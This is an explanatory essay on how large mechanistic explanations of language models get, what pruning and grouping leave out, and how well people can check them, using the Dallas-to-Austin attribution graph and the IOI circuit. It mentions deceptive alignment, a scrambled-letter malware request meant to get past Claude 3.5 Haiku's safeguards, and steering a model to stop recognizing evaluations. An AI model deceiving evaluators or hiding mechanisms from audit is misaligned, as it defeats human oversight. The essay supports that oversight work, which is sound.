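# How Large a Mechanistic Explanation Can Be and Still Be Checked by People, and What Is Lost by Shortening It

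## What a mechanistic explanation is and how large it gets

A mechanistic explanation of a language model is an account of the internal computation that leads from an input to an output. It identifies parts of the model, describes what each responds to, and traces how they affect one another. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces such accounts, took shape around 2020 in work on image-recognition networks and soon moved on to language models. The field appeals partly because a model's good behaviour can be misleading. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural testing and training on human feedback are inadequate against failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing a different goal.

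A complete account of a model's computation would be about as large as the model, which is too large for anyone to read. Every explanation that people do read is therefore shortened, and anyone who wants to base a safety claim on one has to ask what was left out.

### Features and replacement models

The running example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model may have done the same, or it may have memorized the ending from a near-identical sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same answer, so the output alone cannot show which happened.

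Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for a language model. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with many simple units called neurons. Researchers learn little from studying neurons one at a time, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over several neurons.

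Researchers get around this by training a dictionary, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity in a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment. Many respond to something a person can recognize, such as the word "Dallas" or anything to do with Texas. Others make particular outputs more likely, and researchers give these labels such as "say Austin" or "say a capital".

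Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the dictionary used in the Dallas case in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature in the dictionary reads the model's internal state at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the MLP layers at that layer and every later one. Training penalizes the dictionary for reproducing these outputs inaccurately and for keeping many features active. Replacing the MLP layers with the dictionary, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, produces a replacement model. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

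A replacement model only approximates the original. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts, which were harder than average because they excluded prompts on which the original was very confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the exact difference between the original MLP output and the replacement's at every layer and position, and they hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

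### The attribution graph

From the corrected replacement model, software can compute an attribution graph for the prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the differences that the researchers had to add back. An edge from node s to node t carries the direct effect of s on t. For two features,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source feature is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature had activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them would carry 2. With attention held fixed, these direct effects simply add up, so the edges into a feature account for the whole of its input.

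Error nodes mark what the graph leaves unexplained. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and no one can label them. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware whose letters had been scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show where the refusal came from. A dictionary is likely to do worst on unusual inputs, and many of the inputs that worry a safety auditor are unusual.

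The Dallas graph is much more readable. After the researchers grouped related features, the graph showed "Dallas" features driving "Texas" features and "capital" features driving "say a capital" features, with the two paths meeting at "say Austin". A shortcut bypasses the "Texas" step. The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on "say a capital", and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint replication by researchers from five organizations, reports both the intermediate step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

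### Circuits, ablation and the IOI example

An older form of explanation, the circuit, uses larger parts and covers a whole task instead of one prompt. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a given behaviour. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. (A head is a unit of an attention layer that copies information between positions.) The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

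The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The other four classes assist, stand in for the name movers, or make the right answer less likely. The circuit includes 1.1% of all possible pairs of a head and a token position.

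To check a circuit, researchers ablate, or switch off, everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, but zero may be an abnormal value for the rest of the model, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name stands in a certain place but removes the information about which name it is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often lead to significantly different scores.

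Wang and colleagues set out three tests, which much of the later work has kept. Here F is the average margin by which the right name scores above the wrong one, M is the full model, and C is the circuit with the rest of the model ablated.

A circuit C is faithful to the full model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

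Completeness is a stricter standard than faithfulness. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and a researcher finds only one. The circuit will be perfectly faithful but leave out half of what the model uses. A circuit is complete if it still agrees with the model after the same set of parts K is removed from both, that is, if |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small for every possible K. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. There are far too many sets K to test them all. The circuit passed when they chose K at random or by class, but a search for the worst case found a disagreement of 3.09, nearly the model's whole score.

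Finally, minimality requires every part to contribute. For each head, there should be some set K such that removing the head after removing K clearly changes the score. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original score.

The completeness failure matters most for safety work, because someone who read a short, faithful account of the name movers and deleted them to remove the behaviour would find it still there. Faithfulness is also averaged over a task, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that IOI circuits often fail to reproduce the model's own mistakes. Even the figure of 26 depends on not counting the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left all of these running, and when they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

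### How large the graphs are

Features are much finer units than heads, so an explanation built from them has many more parts. Ameisen and colleagues found an average of 88 active features per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the higher rate, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features, which form about 2.8 million pairs. Not every pair can have an edge, because effects run only forwards through the model, but raw graphs still reach millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning, which deletes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output, typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

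Other groups report similar orders of magnitude. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a short factual prompt to Gemma-2-2B routinely gives a graph of 600 to 5,000 features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image-generation model, reports an average of 1.8 million raw edges for image features. Merging nodes that differ mainly in position reduces this average to 274,000, and pruning then reduces it to about 20,700.

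The graphs people end up looking at are far smaller. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features. The version that a human annotator published for the same prompt and model keeps fewer than 2% of them, with 21 features in five supernodes (groups of features under one label). This is not unusual. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) looked at 15 graphs that people had annotated and counted an average of about 34 features in between six and seven supernodes. They cite an estimate that a fully annotated graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Language models can now do the grouping for well under a dollar.

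### From the model to a safety claim

Researchers get from a model to a claim about its safety in several steps. They start with a replacement model that stands in for the original, then produce a full graph, a pruned graph, supernodes, a written story and finally the safety claim. Each step gives them something smaller or more readable than the last, but can also leave something out.

| Link | What happens | What can go missing |
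|---|---|---|
| Model to replacement model | A dictionary takes the place of the MLP layers | Activity the dictionary fails to reproduce; the model's own route to the result |
| Replacement model to full graph | Software computes the direct effects on one prompt | How the model directed its attention; features that mattered by staying inactive |
| Full graph to pruned graph | An algorithm deletes the least influential nodes and edges | Weak effects that may add up |
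| Pruned graph to supernodes | A person or a language model groups features under labels | Differences between the features in a group |
| Supernodes to written story | An author describes the main paths | Side paths, error nodes, dull but necessary parts |
| Written story to safety claim | Someone generalizes | Prompts on which the model works differently |

A pruned graph can keep nearly everything in the full graph and still misdescribe the model, if the replacement model gets its results by a different mechanism. Such a mismatch is hard to notice from the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues found some reason to worry about it when they disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way. The two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but drifted apart as the effects passed through further layers. The graphs also don't explain attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku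 answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to features on the text after option B, but did not show how the model had singled out 1945.

The written story of the Dallas case also leaves out a small but important detail. Lindsey and colleagues describe two-step reasoning that coexists with a shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes only the two steps and presents them as the alternative to "regurgitating a memorized response". This is a fair simplification for a general reader, but an auditor claiming that the model does not rely on memorized associations would need to know about the shortcut. No score would have revealed the omission, because Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour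 their simplified diagrams account for.

The last step, from explaining one prompt to explaining the model's behavior in general, is perhaps the largest. In their replication, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model reached Austin on the Dallas prompt, but not how it handles capitals in general. The published examples are also the ones that worked. The paper that presents the Dallas case estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

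### Size against fidelity

Because every explanation is partial, measuring how fidelity changes with size is more useful than asking only whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers can rank the parts of an explanation by importance, keep more and more of them, and plot the fidelity at each size. Any shortened explanation is then a point on the resulting curve.

For one short prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph completeness score (the share of input to the important nodes that comes from readable nodes) of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measures circuit size for IOI in a model with 32,491 edges. The circuit needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000, about half the model, to reach 95%. The reported sizes double at each step, so the true crossing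 points may be somewhat lower, but going from 90% to 95% clearly took many more edges. A circuit's size therefore means little unless it is reported with the faithfulness level.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, summarizes the curve with two numbers. One is the area under it, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well at many sizes. The other is the area between the curve and perfect agreement with the model, where smaller is better. A circuit can score well on the first and badly on the second, because leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely may let it outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

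A curve of this kind is a limited guide to safety. The acronym graph and the IOI circuit use different measures of fidelity, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A high score also doesn't show which part is missing, and a backup route or a shortcut may barely affect an average but matter a great deal to a safety claim. Anyone who shortens an explanation or relies on a shortened one therefore needs to know what is lost at each step, how quickly the necessary size grows with the task, the model and the accuracy required, and what people can verify about an explanation that no one has read in full.

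## Deciding how much detail a safety claim needs

Some of the detail an auditor cuts from an explanation is unnecessary. Suppose a dozen features respond to Texas, and the model would have answered "Austin" whichever of them was active. A single node labelled "Texas" is enough for a reader who wants to know why the model gave that answer. But someone who plans to delete one of the features, and expects that to remove the concept of Texas from the model, needs to know about the other eleven. How much detail is enough depends on the question, and philosophers of causation have a fairly exact account of how.

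### When leaving out detail costs nothing

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in a 1992 paper on mental causation. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) retells Yablo's example of a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Red" is proportional to the effect because it includes what the pecking depended on and nothing more. "Scarlet" seems too specific, since she would have pecked just as readily at crimson, and "coloured" seems too general, since she would have ignored blue.

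In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo turns this into a test. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any less specific version.

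Yablo's test is too strict because it requires every cause to be proportional to its effect. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, then X being 3 caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have done as well. Woodward accepts this objection, made by Shapiro and Sober, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his interventionist view, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. A causal claim can then go wrong by asserting a dependence that does not exist (falsity) or by leaving out one that does (omission). *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) recommends fixing the effect to be explained and then, other things being equal, preferring the claim that shows more fully what that effect depends on.

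This gives a condition for leaving out detail without losing anything we need. Once we know whether the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether Sophie pecks, so we can drop it. The shade might matter if we asked how hard she pecks. Including it would not be a mistake in either case, since a full list of shades with Sophie's response to each is longer than "red" but just as accurate.

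Woodward also answers two objections from the philosopher Franklin-Hall, both of which have counterparts in interpretability. One objection compares only scarlet and cyan. Sophie always pecks at scarlet and never at cyan, so this contrast fits the data perfectly but leaves out every other shade of red. Similarly, an auditor can get perfect agreement by testing an explanation on a narrow set of prompts.

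In the other case, Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. Franklin-Hall worries that proportionality would favour a single combined cause, "red or tickling or stimulation", because it covers every case. Woodward replies that these are separate variables because an experimenter can change each one independently. Merging them, he argues, hides what would happen if someone blocked one route. A blindfold, for example, stops Sophie from responding to red but not to a tickle. The IOI circuit has a similar structure. Merging the name movers with their backup heads under the label "copies the name" describes the output well enough, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do once the name movers are gone.

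### Measuring the error of a simplified account

An auditor also needs to measure how far a simplified account departs from the network. Approximate causal abstraction, the formal theory for this, treats the network and its explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rules determine the rest. The explanation is an exact abstraction if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the explanation's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and applying it to the explanation.

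*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) shows that any such translation can be broken down into dropping variables, merging variables, and merging the values of a variable. Pruning a graph drops variables, grouping features merges variables, and treating scarlet and crimson as "red" merges values.

Their example is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and each gives zero if its result is negative. A third computes the sum. The network outputs half the total of the three units. For 7 and 4, the units give 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. A much shorter account drops the sum unit, merges the other two, and keeps only which of them is positive. In this account, the network outputs the first number if it is at least as large as the second, and otherwise outputs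 the second.

This account gives the right output for every pair of numbers, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails under a simple intervention. If the network runs on 7 and 4 while its two difference units are set to the values they would have on 4 and 7, which are 0 and 3, it still outputs 7, because half of 0 + 3 + 11 is 7. In the short account, the same change turns "the first is at least as large" from true to false, so the output should be 4. The network adds half the gap between its inputs to half their sum, without ever selecting one of them. An explanation can therefore match every output and still describe a mechanism that the network does not use.

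An interchange intervention, like the one in this test, replaces internal values in one run with values from a run on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the explanation give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness, and Asiaee (2026) describes it the same way in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

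This accuracy is an average, and there are other ways to summarize error. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the error on a single test. For a network L, an explanation H, an input u and an intervention i, it is essentially

e(u, i) = d(τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i))),

where τ translates the network's state into the explanation's terms, ω translates the intervention, and d is a distance that the researcher chooses. (The full definition also translates the input.) They then offer several ways to combine these errors into one score:

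- **Worst case:** the largest error over all inputs and all allowed interventions.
- **Expected error:** the average error over inputs, under whichever intervention makes that average largest.
- **Chance of a serious error:** the probability that the error on an input reaches a threshold β, again under the least favourable intervention.

A rare failure counts in full towards the worst case. It counts towards an average only in proportion to how often it happens.

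There are good reasons not to judge every explanation by its worst case. Beckers and colleagues point out that an abstraction is often meant to exclude rare boundary cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. Most explanations of a language model would fail if they were scored by their worst case over every conceivable intervention, sometimes because of internal states that no prompt could produce. Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem because they use only values that some input does produce. But an attacker trying to get past a model's safeguards searches for exactly the boundary cases that carry little weight in an average, so an auditor cannot set a case aside merely because it is rare.

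Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, uses examples from economics and psychology to argue that researchers should choose a statistic based on their question, such as a mean or the probability of an extreme outcome, before looking for a contrast. Interpretability researchers usually choose the mean. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that scores whether a set of components is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and both scores use averages over inputs. The sufficiency score divides the average performance of the components alone by the average performance of the full model, so inputs where the components do better than the full model can cancel out inputs where they do worse.

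The order of abstraction and approximation also affects the error bound. Beckers and colleagues prove that if an explanation is an exact abstraction of a network and is then approximated to within α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound weakens to a multiple of α, because two network states that are close together may be far apart once translated into the explanation's terms. Attribution graphs follow this less favourable order, since the replacement model approximates the network before anyone prunes the graph or groups its nodes.

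### Three kinds of safety claim

Safety claims fall roughly into three kinds, which need very different amounts of detail. A contribution claim is that a mechanism played a part in one output. A coverage claim is that a mechanism accounts for a behaviour on a stated set of inputs, to within a stated error. An absence claim is that nothing in the model produces the behaviour on any input.

| Claim | What the explanation must contain | Which omissions are harmless |
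|---|---|---|
| Contribution: this mechanism contributed here | The mechanism, and an intervention on the original model that changes the output as expected | Other routes to the same output; what the model does on other prompts |
| Coverage: this mechanism accounts for the behaviour on these inputs | Every part that affects the behaviour on those inputs, including backups, shortcuts and parts that work against it | Distinctions that never change the behaviour on those inputs; mechanisms that act only on others |
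| Absence: no mechanism produces this behaviour on any input | All known routes to the behaviour, and a reason why nothing left out could produce it | Only the details of parts that someone has shown cannot produce it |

In Sophie's case, the claim that redness helped to cause this peck is a contribution claim, and one experiment with a blue target supports it. The claim that her pecking at coloured targets depends on redness is a coverage claim, which requires experiments across the whole range of colours. The claim that only a red target will make her peck is an absence claim. It is false because tickling also makes her peck, which no number of experiments with coloured targets would have revealed.

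The Dallas graph supports a contribution claim well, because swapping in the "California" features changed the original model's answer. The shortcut doesn't weaken this claim, but it would undermine a coverage claim that the model reaches Austin only through Texas. Contribution claims are easier to establish than to refute, because a backup component may take over when researchers ablate the one that contributed to the answer.

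An absence claim requires a limit on what the omitted parts could do, but not a description of everything they do. Worst-case proofs are meant to supply such a limit. Without one, an auditor has to narrow the claim to tested inputs or find grounds for accepting it that do not depend on a person having read the whole explanation.

### A failure that happens once in 1,000 inputs

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one input in 1,000, and an explanation agrees with the model on 99.5% of inputs. Over a million inputs, there will be 1,000 dangerous answers and 5,000 disagreements. The explanation scores 99.5% whether the disagreements include every dangerous answer or none of them, but in the first case it doesn't account for the failure at all. If the score measured only whether answers were correctly classed as dangerous or safe, calling every answer safe would score 99.9% without explaining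 anything.

A higher agreement score helps only once disagreements are rarer than the failure. If 0.1% of answers are dangerous, agreement has to exceed 99.9% to guarantee that the explanation is right about even one of them, and reach 99.99% to guarantee that it is right about 90% of them.

The auditor can instead weight errors by how serious they are. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance d open because different researchers care about different errors. If missing a dangerous answer counts as 1,000 and any other disagreement counts as 1, an explanation that misses every dangerous answer has an average error of 1.004, while one that misses none has an average error of 0.005. An even simpler option is to report agreement separately on the inputs where the model fails, as researchers do.

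Either remedy needs examples of the failure. If the failure happens once in 1,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 3,000 inputs to lower that chance to 5%. For a failure that happens once in a million, it takes about three million. If the failure depends on a trigger phrase that nobody thought to include, no choice of distance will reveal it.

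### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a nearly complete explanation. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, in which large models act as agents and reason at length. Nanda wants researchers to judge their work by measurable tasks, such as discovering a hidden goal in a model built to have one, and to try the simplest methods first.

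The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how researchers used a simple difference between two sets of activations to stop Sonnet, an Anthropic model, from recognizing that it was being evaluated, so they could go back to testing it for misalignment. They did not need to explain the rest of the model, but they would have needed a much fuller explanation to show that Sonnet had no other way of recognizing a test.

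The best argument for explaining only a small part of a model is that people may be unable to understand the whole. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand it. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post defending the opposite view, argues that even with unlimited time and only one question to answer at a time, a perfect answer requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. On this view, interpretability is one imperfect source of evidence among several. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that it is still valuable because its errors may differ from those of other methods.

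In a post giving his personal view, Leo Gao of OpenAI (2025) argues that mechanistic understanding is most useful when researchers cannot distinguish two hypotheses from behaviour alone, for instance whether or not a model is scheming. He compares it to using a debugger after a long struggle with print statements and suddenly discovering several wrong assumptions at once. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models will probably be very different from current ones. A supporter in the comments adds that acting on a partial signal gives models an incentive to obscure it, and that a fuller understanding may be more reliable under that pressure.

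As evidence of progress, Gao says his team has explained behaviours about as complex as IOI with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, though it had to train new models to do so. The IOI circuit has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each. He also concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible.

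For contribution claims, the pragmatic side has the better case, because a small part of the model is enough and an intervention can confirm it. The commenter argues that hidden structure is a reason to give up on complete understanding, but it is just as much a problem for anyone who wants to base an absence claim on a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey, which treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as separate research orientations, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks. How serious that risk is depends largely on models' internal structure. A partial explanation could cover most of a dangerous behaviour if it usually runs through one compact mechanism, but if backups are as common elsewhere as they are in the IOI circuit, unexamined parts of the model could bring the behaviour back.

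## How much explanation a person can check

An explanation that leaves out nothing important is of little use to an auditor who cannot check it. Researchers have tested people on three kinds of checking, which the simplified Dallas diagram can illustrate. A reader can follow the diagram by tracing the arrows from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and confirming that they lead to the model's answer. A reader can also use it to predict what the model will do on another prompt, such as the one about Oakland. Finally, a reader can find a mistake in a version of the diagram, such as a missing arrow for the shortcut that skips Texas.

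Auditing needs people who can find mistakes. A wrong diagram may be easy to follow and may give good predictions on ordinary prompts. The model may do something harmful, or the explanation may misdescribe the model. To find either kind of mistake, the reader has to compare the explanation with something outside it. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) similarly distinguish intrinsic tasks, which require only the explanation, from extrinsic tasks such as safety, where the reader also uses knowledge of the world to work out when a system will go wrong. They say that extrinsic tasks are what people ultimately care about but are harder to test, because every participant has to start with similar knowledge.

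### Following an explanation

Narayanan and colleagues therefore began with the simplest intrinsic task, which they call verification. They recruited 600 people online and showed them rules about the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Each question gave facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and the participant had to decide whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. One pair of experiments varied the length of the rules (2, 6 or 10 lines). Other experiments varied how many new concepts the rules defined (one rule defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing") and how often the same condition appeared.

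Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the average response in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medical version. Each new concept added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds respectively, and each repetition of a condition added 2.4 and 2.1. To the researchers' surprise, people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it applied than when they gave it a name.

Accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded about a quarter of them, nearly all for wrong answers to practice questions. So careful people can follow ten lines of rules if they take their time, but nobody tested them on a thousand lines. If checking one edge of an attribution graph took as long as reading one of these lines, one pass through a pruned graph with 20,000 edges would take 18 to 21 hours.

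*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by much the same team, added two tasks. Participants had to come up with a recommendation themselves, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did, in every task. But the rules were correct by design, so participants never had to check whether the rules described the system accurately.

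### Predicting what a system will do

People can sometimes predict a very complicated system without reading an explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant looked at a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, practised with feedback, and then chose which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

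The researchers expected people to do well only if an algorithm was available (its concept comes readily to mind), compact (its behaviour amounts to a single idea) and aligned (a person applying that idea would get the same results). Participants averaged 85% on algorithms with all three properties (at least 79.6% on each) and 54% on the others (at most 61.6% on each). The amount of computation mattered much less. For example, people could predict how GPT-4o, a large language model, ranked posts by writing quality, but not a ranking by the share of commas in each post's punctuation.

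Part of this result is nearly true by definition, since people will do well at predicting an algorithm that agrees with their own judgement. People could also predict an algorithm well while being wrong about how it worked, which is a more useful finding for auditors. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more even though their description of the algorithm matched it poorly or not at all. For example, when the algorithm ranked posts only by likes, many people thought that retweets, replies or views also counted. They still tended to choose correctly, because posts with many likes usually have more of the others too. Someone who believed this would make a wrong prediction about a post with many likes and few retweets, and a safety auditor has to worry about the equivalent cases in a language model.

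### Noticing mistakes

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people in total. In one, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most got predictions from a simple formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms, and some of these people could also see the formula. A comparison group had no help. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for the apartments on which the researchers compared the groups.

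People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they were no more likely to follow those predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula, including the amount added per bathroom, departed less from the bad prediction than people who could not. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made people's price estimates worse but did not significantly change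 how far they departed from the prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that seeing the formula overloaded people with information. When they added a note about an apartment's unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better in a separate experiment that first asked for their own estimates, but that experiment differed in other ways too.

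An auditor could borrow both ideas by writing down an expected mechanism before opening a graph and by having someone else flag odd inputs. Lindsey and colleagues already do something similar to the first when they settle their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of an intervention. Flagging is harder to copy because nobody has a full list of what counts as odd for a language model, whereas anyone can see that three bathrooms are a lot for one bedroom.

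All of these studies used short rules, feed rankings or a simple formula, and most tested members of the public. None asked people to find an error in an explanation. Even the apartment experiments gave people an accurate explanation and asked them to find errors in the model.

### Reading circuits and graphs

Comparable experiments with people reading circuits or attribution graphs seem not to exist yet. The closest work tends to use language models in place of readers. Patel and colleagues gave a language model the description of a supernode, which is a group of features, and asked it to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. The model chose correctly 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81% of the time for groups that the researchers' software made from the 50 most influential features. This measures how well a description fits its group, but not whether a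 person would notice a missing path. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain the parts of 84 partly artificial circuits. They found the agents promising, but concluded that reliable validation was still the main obstacle.

The evidence is better for graphs in general. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a computer science background to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. The 42 graphs had between 25 and 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. With six edges per node, people failed more than half the time once a graph had 50 or more nodes, and with two, they reached that point at just over 100. Measures of mental effort, including brain activity, rose as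 the graphs got harder and then fell, probably because people had given up.

The researchers stopped at six edges per node because graphs in their pilot studies became unreadable beyond that. A pruned attribution graph with 400 nodes and 20,000 edges has 50 edges per node.

Interpretability researchers explore their graphs interactively. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw graphs "not particularly useful" and rely on an interactive interface to follow paths and label what lies along them. Yoghourdjian and colleagues note that other studies of very large graphs also let people filter or group them, so that only a small part is on screen at a time. This makes a large graph usable, but readers may miss an unexpected route to the output because they see only the parts that they or the software selects. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, a 2018 survey of graph-reading experiments, found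 that researchers rarely test the limits of such diagrams directly and mostly use sizes they assume people can handle.

### How long the work takes

Interpretability researchers have published a few estimates of how long their own work takes, based on their impressions and not on timed measurements. Lindsey and colleagues say that someone with "a trained eye" can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes additional time. Anthropic's estimate is a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) quotes a podcast's figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer.

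Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits from models that OpenAI had trained to have few connections. They picked circuits that looked simple, including one with only 12 nodes and 9 edges. The day included removing superfluous nodes by hand and running interventions to test their descriptions of the rest. Someone who spends two hours on a graph with hundreds of nodes cannot check every node as carefully.

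The extra work helped Gao and colleagues find a mistake in a model. One of their circuits measures how deeply a list of brackets is nested by averaging over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close the brackets wrongly. The model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Auditors want explanations that reveal failures like this, and this circuit was small enough for people to understand in full.

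At two hours each, reading the graphs for 1,000 prompts would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Other goals cost more:

| Goal | Graphs to read | Hours | Years for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Have a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 inputs | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
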